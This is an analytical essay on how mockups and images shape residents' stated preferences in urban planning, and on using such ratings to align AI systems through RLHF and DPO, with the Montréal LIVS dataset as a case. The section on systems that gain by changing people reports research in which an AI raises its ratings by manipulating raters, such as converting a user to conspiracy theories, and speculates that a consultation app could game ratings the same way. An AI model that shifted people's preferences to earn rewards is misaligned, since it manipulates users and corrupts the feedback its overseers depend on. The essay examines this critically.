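Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, say that measuring preferences is more like architecture than archaeology, because it builds values instead of uncovering them. They propose a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in construction, which must take account of whether the purpose is prediction or design. A city forecasting how many people will use a park would presumably want residents to answer with as little thought as they will give to going there on a Saturday morning, whereas a city deciding what to build has more reason to help them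 think.

People construct preferences from things they already care about. The students presumably liked both likely wins and big wins before the experiment, and the form of the question changed how much weight they gave each. Similarly, a resident may firmly favour shade, quiet and parking but have no idea how many parking spaces a row of trees is worth. A leafy picture might change only how many spaces they would give up for the trees.

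If this is right, requiring people to have prior preferences would disqualify much more than their answers about mockups. In *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices*, Poe shows that many of the oddities in survey answers also occur when people make actual choices, and considers this a strength of surveys. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses surveys but trusts purchases, but it doesn't show that either is good evidence of what people want, because they could both have the same fault.

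### Practice and feedback

The economist Charles Plott offered a more optimistic account in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are, so their early answers contain errors that experience removes.

Some evidence supports him. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe experiments in which people who lost money to a money pump soon stopped reversing their preferences. The participants applied the lesson to new tasks, even hypothetical ones about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. But Loomes and colleagues point out that people seldom face such direct penalties for inconsistency in ordinary markets. The participants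 may also have learned only how to avoid a penalty, rather than what they like.

Loomes and colleagues then tested the effect of ordinary market experience, without a money pump. Their 175 participants bought and sold a safe bet and a long shot in six-round auctions. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and this gap shrank with practice. By the sixth round, it was no longer statistically significant in the market prices, although it remained in individual answers.

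Preference reversals hardly declined between the first round and the sixth. Based on selling prices, the number of participants who made the usual reversal fell from 49 to 42, while the number who made the opposite reversal rose from 10 to 19. Based on buying prices, the number who made the usual reversal rose from 39 to 41. Loomes and colleagues suggest that practice teaches people how the auction works without changing how they arrive at a value.

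*Preference Discovery*, a more recent economics paper, similarly distinguishes learning about circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. Residents at the Montréal workshop probably learned more about how to write prompts than about parks.

Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, found that practice can even create differences between groups. Tufano randomly assigned 200 students in Norwich, England, to 32 separate markets. The students tasted a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet fizzy drink, and then stated how much they would have to be paid to drink 60 ml more. Each market ran for six rounds, and after every round its members saw the price that their answers had produced.

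If the students were discovering how much they disliked the drink, average demands should have stayed about the same across markets. In the first round, the market a student was in explained 17 per cent of the variation in demands, which is about what chance would produce. By the sixth round it explained 57 per cent, because students had moved towards the price in their own market.

The students had tasted the drink themselves, so the price gave them no information about how it tasted to them. They may have used the price to judge what pay was fair, but then the "fair" amount depended on which room they were in. Tufano also exposed students to arbitrary starting prices, as in the social-security-number experiment, and these had no significant effect. The other people in the room had more influence than the experimenter's number, and the same could be true at a consultation.

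Stable answers don't prove that people have discovered a preference either. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies of everyday consumer decisions. It finds that context affects people's choices more than the amounts they say they would pay. It attributes this difference to their knowledge of market prices, and predicts it only for features that those prices reflect. A public square has no market price for residents to know. They also get little practice at choosing a design, because the city will probably rebuild the square only once in a generation.

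### Preferences that people state badly

People may also have a preference and fail to put it into words. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices as they wrote, and their bonus could depend on what the agent chose. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

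| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The AI scored 65 per cent with no information, 71 per cent with people's own written instructions and 74 per cent with their choices. The gap between 71 and 74 per cent is small but too large to put down to chance. The instructions added six points and the choices added nine, so the instructions conveyed about two thirds of the useful information in the choices. As few as two choices, from the harder questions, were enough to match the instructions.

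The AI-written instructions are the best evidence that people had preferences they stated badly. Predictions from these instructions were about as accurate as predictions from the choices themselves, so the information could be put into words, but people had left some of it out. People wrote 239 characters on average, and the AI wrote 1,546. Accuracy also depended on how well the AI wrote the instructions. GPT-5.4 predicted 74 per cent of choices from Claude's instructions and 71 per cent from its own.

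An agent given a person's choices was more accurate than one given instructions in the person's own words for 46 per cent of participants and less accurate for 28 per cent, with a tie for the rest. Excluding ties, 56 per cent of participants picked the agent that was more accurate for them, which is not significantly better than chance. When the choices and the instructions pointed to different answers, an agent given both followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time if it ran on Claude and 49 per cent if it ran on GPT-5.4.

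The choices had the greatest advantage among people who most often broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. People who never broke the rules communicated their preferences about equally well either way.

The experiment shows that the choices had a stable basis, but not that people had stored a preference. Someone who constructs every answer in the same way is also predictable. The roulette student chose the safe bet three times out of three and priced the long shot higher three times out of three, so either habit would have been easy to predict. Ellis and Huang's participants made both sets of choices in the same format within about half an hour. A harder test would be to use people's choices between lotteries to predict the prices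 they put on them.

Unlike a lottery, which a few numbers describe completely, a park has more features that someone might care about than any list could cover. Residents would also have to choose between descriptions or pictures of parks, so their choices would reflect any influence the pictures had. The same is true of the hearts that people placed on images in Montréal.

On the other hand, parks are probably harder to describe than lotteries, so people may leave out even more of what they want. A city that relied only on written comments would then miss some of residents' real preferences, which is a good argument for showing residents pictures.

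### Two towns

Suppose two towns, Alder and Birch, have identical residents, budgets and squares to rebuild. Alder shows its residents a picture of the square at lunchtime, with people sitting under trees. Birch shows the square on a summer evening, paved and open, with children playing and a band setting up. Both pictures are faithful, because each shows a design the town could build and afford. After months of discussion, Alder's residents want trees and seating, and Birch's want open space. Residents of both towns give sensible reasons, rank the alternatives consistently and have the same preferences a year later as they did after the discussion.

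If the residents had a settled preference between these designs at the start, it was the same in both towns, so residents of one town are now mistaken about which design they prefer. If they had no settled preference, the residents of both towns may be right about what they now prefer.

*The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) gives a reason to think that neither town need be mistaken. In one example, a person is choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one near nature. The person cares about space, commuting and nature, but may have no attitude that settles how much each is worth relative to the others. Beautiful pictures of nature on the estate agent's walls might tip the choice, and neither choice would be a mistake.

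Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people ought to settle on precise and consistent preferences, but there may be several permissible ways to do so. It is a fallacy to conclude that, because people ought to have a precise preference, they already have one for an economist to measure.

On this view, Alder and Birch made the same vague preference precise in different ways. But people also have some definite preferences, and a picture can distort those while making vaguer ones precise. If residents of both towns already cared far more about step-free access than about trees or concerts, and Alder's picture led it to choose a terrace with steps, Alder made a mistake by its own standards.

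The towns could test for a prior preference by showing each the other's picture. If Birch switched to trees while Alder kept its choice, both had probably leaned towards trees all along. If they swapped designs, neither had much of a prior preference, and people were following the latest picture. If neither changed its choice, both now have firm preferences, though people may just be sticking to what they said before. Like the two towns, Tufano's markets started alike and ended up different, but nobody moved the students to a different market to see whether their demands would last.

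Even if Alder is not mistaken, its residents could complain that an official decided the future of their square by picking the picture. This complaint is about power, and it would be fair whether or not the residents had a preference beforehand.

### The search for a true preference

Many economists respond to inconsistent answers by trying to work out what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences economists could read by removing the shell. For a mockup, the approach would mean removing the effects of sunshine and camera angle to find what the resident truly wants.

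In one experiment they use as an example, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Likewise, if a city gets different ratings for sunny and overcast images of the same park, the difference doesn't show which rating is distorted.

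Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but unlimited attention, information, reasoning power and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he can follow the display, as Joe does, without error. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore reveal no preference between cake and fruit.

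This is a strong argument against a complete hidden ranking, but it allows for ordinary mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical energy. A resident who supports a plaza because she mistook a flight of steps for a ramp has also made a mistake, and calling it one doesn't require positing an inner agent.

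Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification without assuming an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which requires a person's preferences to fit together. But Alder's and Birch's preferences each fit together. Thoma notes that Beck relies on additional reasons to deal with such cases, and replies that an economist who does this is no longer simply deferring to what people want. Likewise, a planner who decided that both towns "really" want trees, because trees are good for them, might be making good policy but wouldn't be reporting a finding about residents' preferences.

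### Judging how people reached their answer

If people often have no earlier preference to compare their answers with, a city can judge the answers by how people arrived at them. Under this procedural standard, an answer is good evidence if the person was informed about the proposal, saw a balanced set of options, and still endorses the answer on reflection. A preference formed at the meeting can then count, but the answer of someone who never learned the cost, or who saw only a flattering picture, would not.

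*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to put the building code into practice. Two managers of oyster habitat learned a more deliberate way of judging, practised it on a familiar decision and then applied it to the real problem. The resulting weights seemed free of the prominence effect, in which the most important feature counts for too much when people choose. This is encouraging, but a test on two professionals is little evidence of how the method would work at an evening meeting with forty residents.

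Endorsement on reflection is the hardest part of the standard to apply. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences on the roulette bets and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. Their answers would therefore meet the standard despite being inconsistent. The nine students' revised answers might also meet it too easily, because some may have given in to the interviewer, who became more directive as the students held out.

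What people endorse can also depend on how they describe the problem to themselves. Infante and colleagues recount how the statistician Leonard Savage found that his choices between gambles violated his theory of rational choice. He redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, which reassured him that the theory was right. Someone less committed to the theory might have thought about the gambles just as carefully and kept the original choices.

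Alder and Birch don't yet meet the standard, because each saw only one picture. If residents of both towns saw both pictures, with the order varied between people, the towns might well agree. If they still disagreed, both answers would meet the standard. That is enough for a city that only needs a fair basis for a decision. But the city should report that residents favoured trees after seeing these two pictures, not simply that they want trees, because that would imply they would have said so whatever they were shown.

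### Foreseeing life in the new square

Someone with no prior preference can still be wrong about how a new square will affect her life. *Preference Discovery* notes that people might not need experience to find out what they like if they could predict it. A mockup could help them predict it, as one did for the group in Japan that recoiled from its own proposal.

But looking at a picture of a square also makes people think about the square. The psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman called the resulting error a focusing illusion, in which people judging how good a life is give too much weight to whatever has their attention. In their 1998 study, students in the American Midwest and southern California were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected someone like themselves to be more satisfied in California, probably because the comparison made them think about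 the weather.

A resident studying a mockup of a planned square is in a similar position. Once the square opens, she will mostly cross it while thinking about work or dinner, so it will probably improve her days less than she expects. A written question also directs her attention to the square, so it can create the same illusion, but pictures may strengthen it by giving extra weight to visible features.

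People's present feelings can affect such predictions too. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, regardless of when the snack would arrive. A sunny mockup shown on a cold evening might likewise make residents want a terrace they will seldom use.

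A facilitator could try to widen residents' attention by asking them to describe an ordinary Tuesday in November, from leaving home to going to bed, and then asking where the new square would fit in. This is only a suggestion, but a city could test residents' predictions about their daily lives. It could ask some residents to predict from a description how often they would use the square, ask others to predict from a picture, and compare both groups' predictions with what people do after it opens. If the picture group predicted more accurately, the picture would have helped people foresee how they would use the square, even if it also changed what they said they wanted. None of the experiments on images and stated preferences checked how people used a finished street or park.

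Asking residents how happy the square has made them would be a weaker test, because the question can lead them to overstate the square's effect on their happiness (the focusing illusion). Counting visits avoids this problem but misses residents who never sit in the square and enjoy seeing its trees from their windows.

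## Using image-based answers to align AI systems

Residents' ratings of generated images, such as images of parks, can help a city choose a design, and they can also help train an AI system. This training is part of value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with what people value. The ratings could contribute in three ways. A developer could tune an image model on them so that it draws streets more like the ones residents preferred. A city could use them to write rules for a planning system, such as software that scores streets and recommends which to repair first. Or a company could treat them as general evidence of public values and use them to train an assistant that doesn't draw streets.

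If tuning makes an image model draw the wrong benches, residents will see them and can complain. They are much less likely to notice that a repair budget or a chatbot's advice stems from a rating somebody gave a picture years earlier.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

The best-known way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs, a program assigns scores that predict their choices, and further training makes the model produce higher-scoring outputs. The prediction uses the same formula as the choice experiments, with each picture's score in place of an option's value.

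*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program improves its scores. The program calculates a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice, and adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. Suppose A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, which gives A a 62 per cent chance of being picked. If a resident picks A, the loss is 0.47 and the scores move a little further apart. If she picks B, the loss is 0.97 and the program makes a larger correction in B's favour. An answer of "no preference" counts as half a vote for each and moves the scores closer together.

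Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, without separate scores. For a diffusion model, training measures how much more accurately the model removes noise from each picture than a frozen copy of the original does. It rewards a larger gain on the preferred picture than on the rejected one, which makes the model more likely to draw pictures like the preferred one.

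Both methods usually assume a fixed probability that people will prefer one output to another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that developers therefore treat disagreement between raters as noise that averages out with enough ratings. But a sunny picture can sway most raters in the same direction, and this assumption leaves no way to distinguish that influence from a preference.

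### The Montréal dataset

Mushkani and colleagues tuned an image model on ratings by people in Montréal. They spent two years building the dataset, LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), with 30 community organisations, including neighbourhood councils, disability charities and faith groups. In six workshops, 28 people looked at pairs of pictures of existing public spaces and described their reactions. This produced 634 ideas about what makes a place inclusive, which participants and researchers merged and ranked until six criteria remained.

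| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Accessibility | Use by people of all abilities, with ramps, tactile paving and clear signs |
| Safety | Freedom from crime, hazards and harassment |
| Comfort | Seats, shade, cleanliness, and shelter from noise and weather |
| Invitingness | Greenery, open layouts and whatever else makes people come in and stay |
| Inclusivity | No exclusionary design, support for cultural and religious needs, signs in several languages |
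| Diversity | Different groups of people and a range of uses |

The team generated the pictures for rating with Stable Diffusion XL. They started with the 440 prompts from the WeDesign workshop and used GPT-4o to write about 2,910 more. For each prompt, they generated up to 20 pictures and kept the four that were least alike. After quality checks, 13,462 pictures remained.

Eighteen participants then compared these pictures in pairs on a website. Each pair came with three of the six criteria, picked at random, because people found six tiring. For each criterion, participants moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle. Their instructions were to give personal opinions about the place itself and disregard any people or animals in it. The instructions also included the warning that "center positions provide no distinct preference data", which may have discouraged neutral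 answers.

The annotators produced 37,710 usable comparisons, about 2,100 each, and the team used 35,510 of them to tune the model. Because each person made so many of the judgements, one annotator's unusual taste in paving could noticeably affect what the model learned about Montréal.

DPO needs one winner per pair, so the team reduced the three sliders to a single label by majority vote. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers the left picture for comfort and invitingness but strongly prefers the right one for accessibility, because the left one has steps. The left picture wins two to one, so training favours the picture with steps. The label doesn't record how strong the objection was or that it concerned steps. The team also didn't use neutral answers in the tuning.

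### Where the tuned model matched residents' choices

After the tuning, 25 residents compared pictures from the tuned model with pictures from the original. (The 2025 paper gives the total as 2,200 comparisons, but its counts add up to 2,100, the figure in later publications.)

| Outcome | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the tuned model | 700 | 33.3% |
| Preferred the original | 300 | 14.3% |
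| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), residents who had a preference chose the tuned model's images 70 per cent of the time. The paper's 95 per cent confidence interval of 67 to 73 per cent is too narrow, because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent when 25 people made about 84 each. The tuning probably did produce images that these residents liked better, but they recorded no preference in more than half of the comparisons.

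The gains were largest for comfort and invitingness, which also had the most training data. The tuned model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs still appeared only sometimes. When the team tuned a version on accessibility alone and asked it for a shopping mall with wide aisles and ramps, it drew more stairs. This is probably because annotators could only choose between the pictures they were given. If neither picture has a usable ramp, choosing the better one teaches the model very little about ramps.

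Neutral answers were most common for inclusivity and diversity. Some neutral answers came from similar-looking pairs or vague prompts, and GPT-4o's prompts led to more of them than the residents' own. But Mushkani's dissertation reports that neutral answers stayed common for these two criteria even when both pictures were clear and quite different. Participants explained that inclusion often depends on symbols and local context that a picture does not show. Collecting more picture ratings is unlikely to fix this, and a city would do better to ask about inclusion in another way.

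Most participants leaned towards the tuned model, but two who had joined after the criteria workshops showed no clear preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that taking part in the workshops affects how people see the improvement. Two people are far too few to establish this, but if it held in a larger group, the tuned model would match the taste of people who had come to share the project's vocabulary, and other Montréal residents might not find it better.

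The evaluation compared two versions of Stable Diffusion XL. It did not test whether residents would have preferred an architect's drawing to either, or whether a park built from the tuned pictures would suit them better.

### Rules for a planning system

The same research programme also produced Street Review, a system for rating real streets. Twenty-eight residents described what makes a street welcoming, and their descriptions led to four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people rated 120 photographs of 20 streets, and a model trained on those ratings scored about 45,000 street photographs from across the city.

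The model accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in ratings in its test set, but the ratings covered only 60 viewpoints, of which about nine were in the test set. This result shows that the method can work, but there is too little data to trust it in a neighbourhood unlike the 20 streets. The raters saw photographs, so no image generator could have influenced their ratings.

Mushkani proposes that cities keep a value register, a public and regularly revised list of the standards a planning system may apply. The register separates standards that residents broadly agree on from contested ones. The system can use the agreed standards as benchmarks, but contested ones have to go to a standing panel of residents, which could also recommend switching a system off. Under these rules, a city may use generated pictures to help people come up with ideas and discuss them, but may not present the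 pictures as evidence of public support.

This restriction makes sense because details that nobody requested in a picture can end up in a rule. Mushkani notes that prompts about safety sometimes produced images of police or security guards that nobody had requested. Suppose a resident gives such a picture a high safety rating because of its good lighting. A program trained on that rating could learn the rule that guards make a street safe, and applying it would make the street worse for residents whom the police often stop.

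Discussion can reveal such disagreements. When the Street Review groups talked about the photographs, some people reinterpreted the criteria and changed their ratings. *Negotiative Alignment* (2025) goes further by proposing to update a model's settings as the people affected negotiate, and to keep a record of their disagreements. Both approaches treat the ratings as a starting point for debating the rules, which seems right when the rules will apply to people who gave no ratings.

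### Ratings as general evidence of values

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether ratings measure values even when no pictures are involved. They examined two datasets in which people had scored AI answers or the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One person saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

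These are extreme cases, but milder inconsistency was common. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points about 17 per cent of the time. Less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of requests.

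This does not show that the consistent raters were right, because people can be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better model. They also accept that people often have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, but they think that on difficult questions about values, the target of alignment may be "partially formed by the asking".

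They recommend showing raters some items twice, which takes little effort and would suit a study of mockups. Repeated items can show that a rater is careless or has no opinion, but they may not show that a picture influenced the answer. If sunshine makes a park look better the first time a rater sees the picture, it will probably do so the second time too, and the rater will pass the check by giving consistent answers.

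### The circularity argument

Training an image model on ratings of its own pictures raises a further problem:

1. The system makes the images that people rate.
2. The images influence the ratings.
3. The ratings train the system.
4. So the system learns partly from its own influence, and its success at matching the ratings is weaker evidence that it matches what people want.

The first and third premises were true in Montréal. Experiments elsewhere, such as the one on car-free streets, give the second premise good support, but nobody measured how much the pictures influenced the Montréal annotators. The team also tuned the model only once, so any influence had little chance to build up.

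The argument does not establish how large the problem is. Comparing pictures in pairs removes part of it, because influences that both pictures share tend to cancel out. If both show a wooden bench, the choice between them contains no information about wood, so training on it neither strengthens nor corrects the model's tendency to draw wooden benches. The generator also did not influence the choice of the six criteria, which came from pictures of existing places.

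### An illustrative loop

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when the loop would do lasting harm. Suppose residents want v trees on a street and the system's pictures show m. The pictures pull people's answers towards m by a share a, so the number they report is

r = (1 − a)v + am.

Here a is the anchoring index. If residents want 30 trees, the pictures show 10, and a is 0.3, residents report 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24. A city that planted the number they reported would plant six trees too few.

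Suppose the developer retrains the system after each round, moving m a share h of the way towards r. With h = 0.5, the pictures show 17 trees after one round, 21.6 after two and 24.5 after three. They eventually reach 30, because each report is closer to the residents' wish than the last pictures were. As long as the wish does not change and a is below 1, the pictures' influence on the reports only slows this process. If a is 1, people just repeat what they see, and the pictures stay the same.

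The result changes if the pictures also alter what people want. Suppose v moves a share d of the way towards m each round. In each round, m then rises by k(v − m), where k = h(1 − a), while v falls by d(v − m). The sum d·m + k·v therefore never changes, so if the first pictures showed m₀ trees and residents first wanted v₀, both numbers settle at

(d·m₀ + k·v₀) ÷ (d + k).

The table shows where they settle when h is 0.5 and d is 0.05. Residents want 30 trees at the start in every case.

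| Trees in the first pictures | Weaker pull (a = 0.3) | Stronger pull (a = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.5 | 23.3 |
| 50 | 32.5 | 36.7 |

In all four cases, the pictures end up showing exactly what residents want. Residents would give the system full marks in a satisfaction survey each time, even though the number of trees that identical residents end up wanting differs by as much as 13 depending on which pictures they started with. High agreement between a system and its users therefore does not by itself show that the system adapted to them. The developer also needs to know what users wanted before they saw any pictures.

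In the model, drift doesn't build up if each round uses new residents who haven't seen the earlier pictures, and m approaches 30. This remedy would fail if the pictures had already spread through the city on posters and social media. Real preferences don't reduce to one number, and nobody has estimated d for mockups, so only the model's general pattern is worth using.

### Systems that gain by changing people

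The system in this loop only adjusts to the ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a system trained to earn high ratings over time can also raise its ratings by changing the raters' preferences.

In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. If the system has more than two turns, it gets the highest total by converting him, and he will be pleased with the service.

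The Montréal tuning created no such incentive, because it used a fixed set of single comparisons. Training a consultation app to collect as many hearts as possible over several months could create one. The app might get more hearts by getting residents used to pictures it draws well than by learning to draw the ramps they asked for.

A developer could try to prevent this by training only on people's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues object that this can lock people into those preferences. If Bob believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, the system will keep showing them to him. In a consultation, the same policy would have given the Japanese group the street full of screens that it proposed and then recoiled from.

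Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often can't do anything. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. They also show that the same mathematics can describe a harmful influence or a welcome one, depending on the story attached to it. A planner therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether a mural in a picture reminded a resident of her mother or gave her a new idea about murals, so somebody has to ask her.

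### Steering the raters deliberately

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately tried to influence raters to choose by the rule built into their training program. Training programs need such a rule to interpret people's choices, and they learn the wrong preferences if people choose by a different one.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. Someone who wants a high final score might prefer either the route with more points so far or the one that reflected better decisions and left the vehicle well placed to finish.

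The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other. Showing the relevant number beside each route worked for both rules, and so did training people to calculate it. Changing the wording of the question had a clear effect only in some settings. Training in one game shifted people's choices in another for the simpler rule, based on points, but not for the harder one.

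Each game scored everyone the same way, so the steering changed people's stated preferences but not their goal. In several conditions, the program also learned the game's true scoring more reliably from the steered answers. Steering can therefore make answers more accurate when a correct answer exists. A park has no official score, so nobody could check in the same way whether steering residents had helped.

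### What AI writing aids do to opinions

Experiments on writing aids provide the best evidence that using a generative tool can change what people think. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that participants whose AI assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as those who wrote without AI. Participants with the biased assistant were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

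The largest recent test is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. People wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an assistant offered biased completions, and a survey afterwards showed that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

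Digital Watch also reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that people who write with a biased assistant express the biased view themselves, which can change their attitude. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related process, in which people stop searching their memory for ideas and start assessing and elaborating on the ones the AI presents.

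This is a problem for the view that prompted images are safer than shown ones. The anchoring experiments suggest that people would discount a number of trees that nobody chose. But the writing experiments suggest that people are influenced more when they take part, and a resident who types "wooden bench" after a model shows her one has put the model's idea into her own words. Both effects could be real, since people may discount an arbitrary quantity while adopting an attractive feature.

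The comparison is limited because the researchers had made the assistants argue for one side. An image generator mostly adds details at random or by default, and those details don't always favour the same policy. Nobody has compared prompted and shown images in the same experiment, so it is too early to say which influences residents more.

### Other ways of asking

A defender of image-based ratings can reply that every way of asking influences the answers. A written question about benches also makes people think about benches, and people rank the same two bets differently depending on whether they are asked to choose between them or to put a price on each. If so, the fact that pictures influence answers is not a reason to reject pictures in particular.

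Some influences on residents' answers are easier to correct than others. A city official may write a slanted questionnaire, but the answers don't train the official to write the next one. When an image model generates the pictures that residents judge and is then trained on their answers, its tendencies can feed back into its own training. Using several methods with different faults would help. If residents favour shade in a written survey, in ratings of photographs and in ratings of pictures from two unrelated models, the tendencies of one generator are unlikely to explain that preference.

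Words can also mislead. The reactor requests got opposite scores even though they meant the same thing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that when people write with AI, readers can get a distorted impression of their opinions. A city that replaced pictures with written comments could therefore misjudge residents who used a chatbot to write theirs. People also leave things out of written instructions, as Ellis and Huang found with lotteries.

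Better questions might recover what people leave out. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposes that a language model interview people before it acts for them, asking open-ended questions that depend on their earlier answers. The researchers observe that people don't fully know their own preferences and so write incomplete prompts. They conclude that interviews can overcome many of the difficulties of relying on prompts or labelled examples. If a resident asked only for "a comfortable bench" and the model asked who would use it, she might explain that her father can't stand up without armrests.

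This supports asking questions more strongly than showing pictures, though the two can work together. The circularity argument still applies, because the interviewing model chooses which subjects come up, and if developers train it on the answers, its questions will influence what it learns. A person could still check the transcript, where a leading question is easier to spot than an attractive sky that makes a pictured proposal look better.

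### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers would have the wrong target even if they could measure preferences perfectly. They reject the idea that an AI system is aligned with one person when it satisfies that person's preferences, or with many people when it satisfies their combined preferences. They also deny that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that rational agents have to maximise expected utility.

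Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to relying on preferences mainly because a preference shows which option someone ranks higher but not why, so it gives poor guidance about new cases. People build preferences from values such as beauty, health and honesty. The researchers suggest modelling a decision in three steps: people evaluate the options by each value, weigh the values against one another if they can, and then decide. Sometimes the values can't be put on a common scale, and the person has no preference to report.

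LIVS recorded something close to the first step, since each annotator judged each picture by separate criteria. A majority vote then replaced the annotators' own weighing of those criteria. This was crude because it counted every criterion equally and ignored how strongly people felt, so a resident could not indicate that they would never trade a ramp for two comfortable benches.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. For a planning tool, one standard might be that every proposal has a step-free route. Such a rule would have the advantage of not depending on whether a particular picture of steps looked charming.

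But someone still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what they see during it, and a glossy picture can influence a vote on a standard just as it can influence a rating. Standards also don't settle every choice. Once a bench is accessible, durable and affordable, the best reason to make it green may be that people like green. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this by accepting learning from ratings in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Their argument is strongest for a broad system, which will have to handle cases that no rater considered.

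### How much influence each use can tolerate

Residents' answers can be useful for tuning an image model even when pictures have influenced them a good deal, provided people use the model only to explore ideas. In the illustrative loop, pictures with 10 trees led residents who wanted 30 to report 24, and a model tuned on that answer would still draw a more useful street than before. Residents can reject its pictures or ask for different ones. The developer should recruit new raters for each round and check separately for features such as ramps, which the model may never learn to draw from ratings.

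Influence from pictures is acceptable only if the resulting planning rule would be the same without it. If a picture pulls answers 30% of the way toward what it shows, residents who want 30 trees on a street will report wanting 24 after seeing a street with 10, and 36 after seeing one with 50. Both answers support a rule of at least 20 trees per street, but only the second supports a rule of at least 30. A city can check for this by showing different pictures to two groups of residents and adopting only the rules that both groups support. It can use pictures freely to find out which subjects the rules should cover. For rules about access or policing, it also needs to hear from the people a mistake would harm, because most raters may never notice details such as steps that block access.

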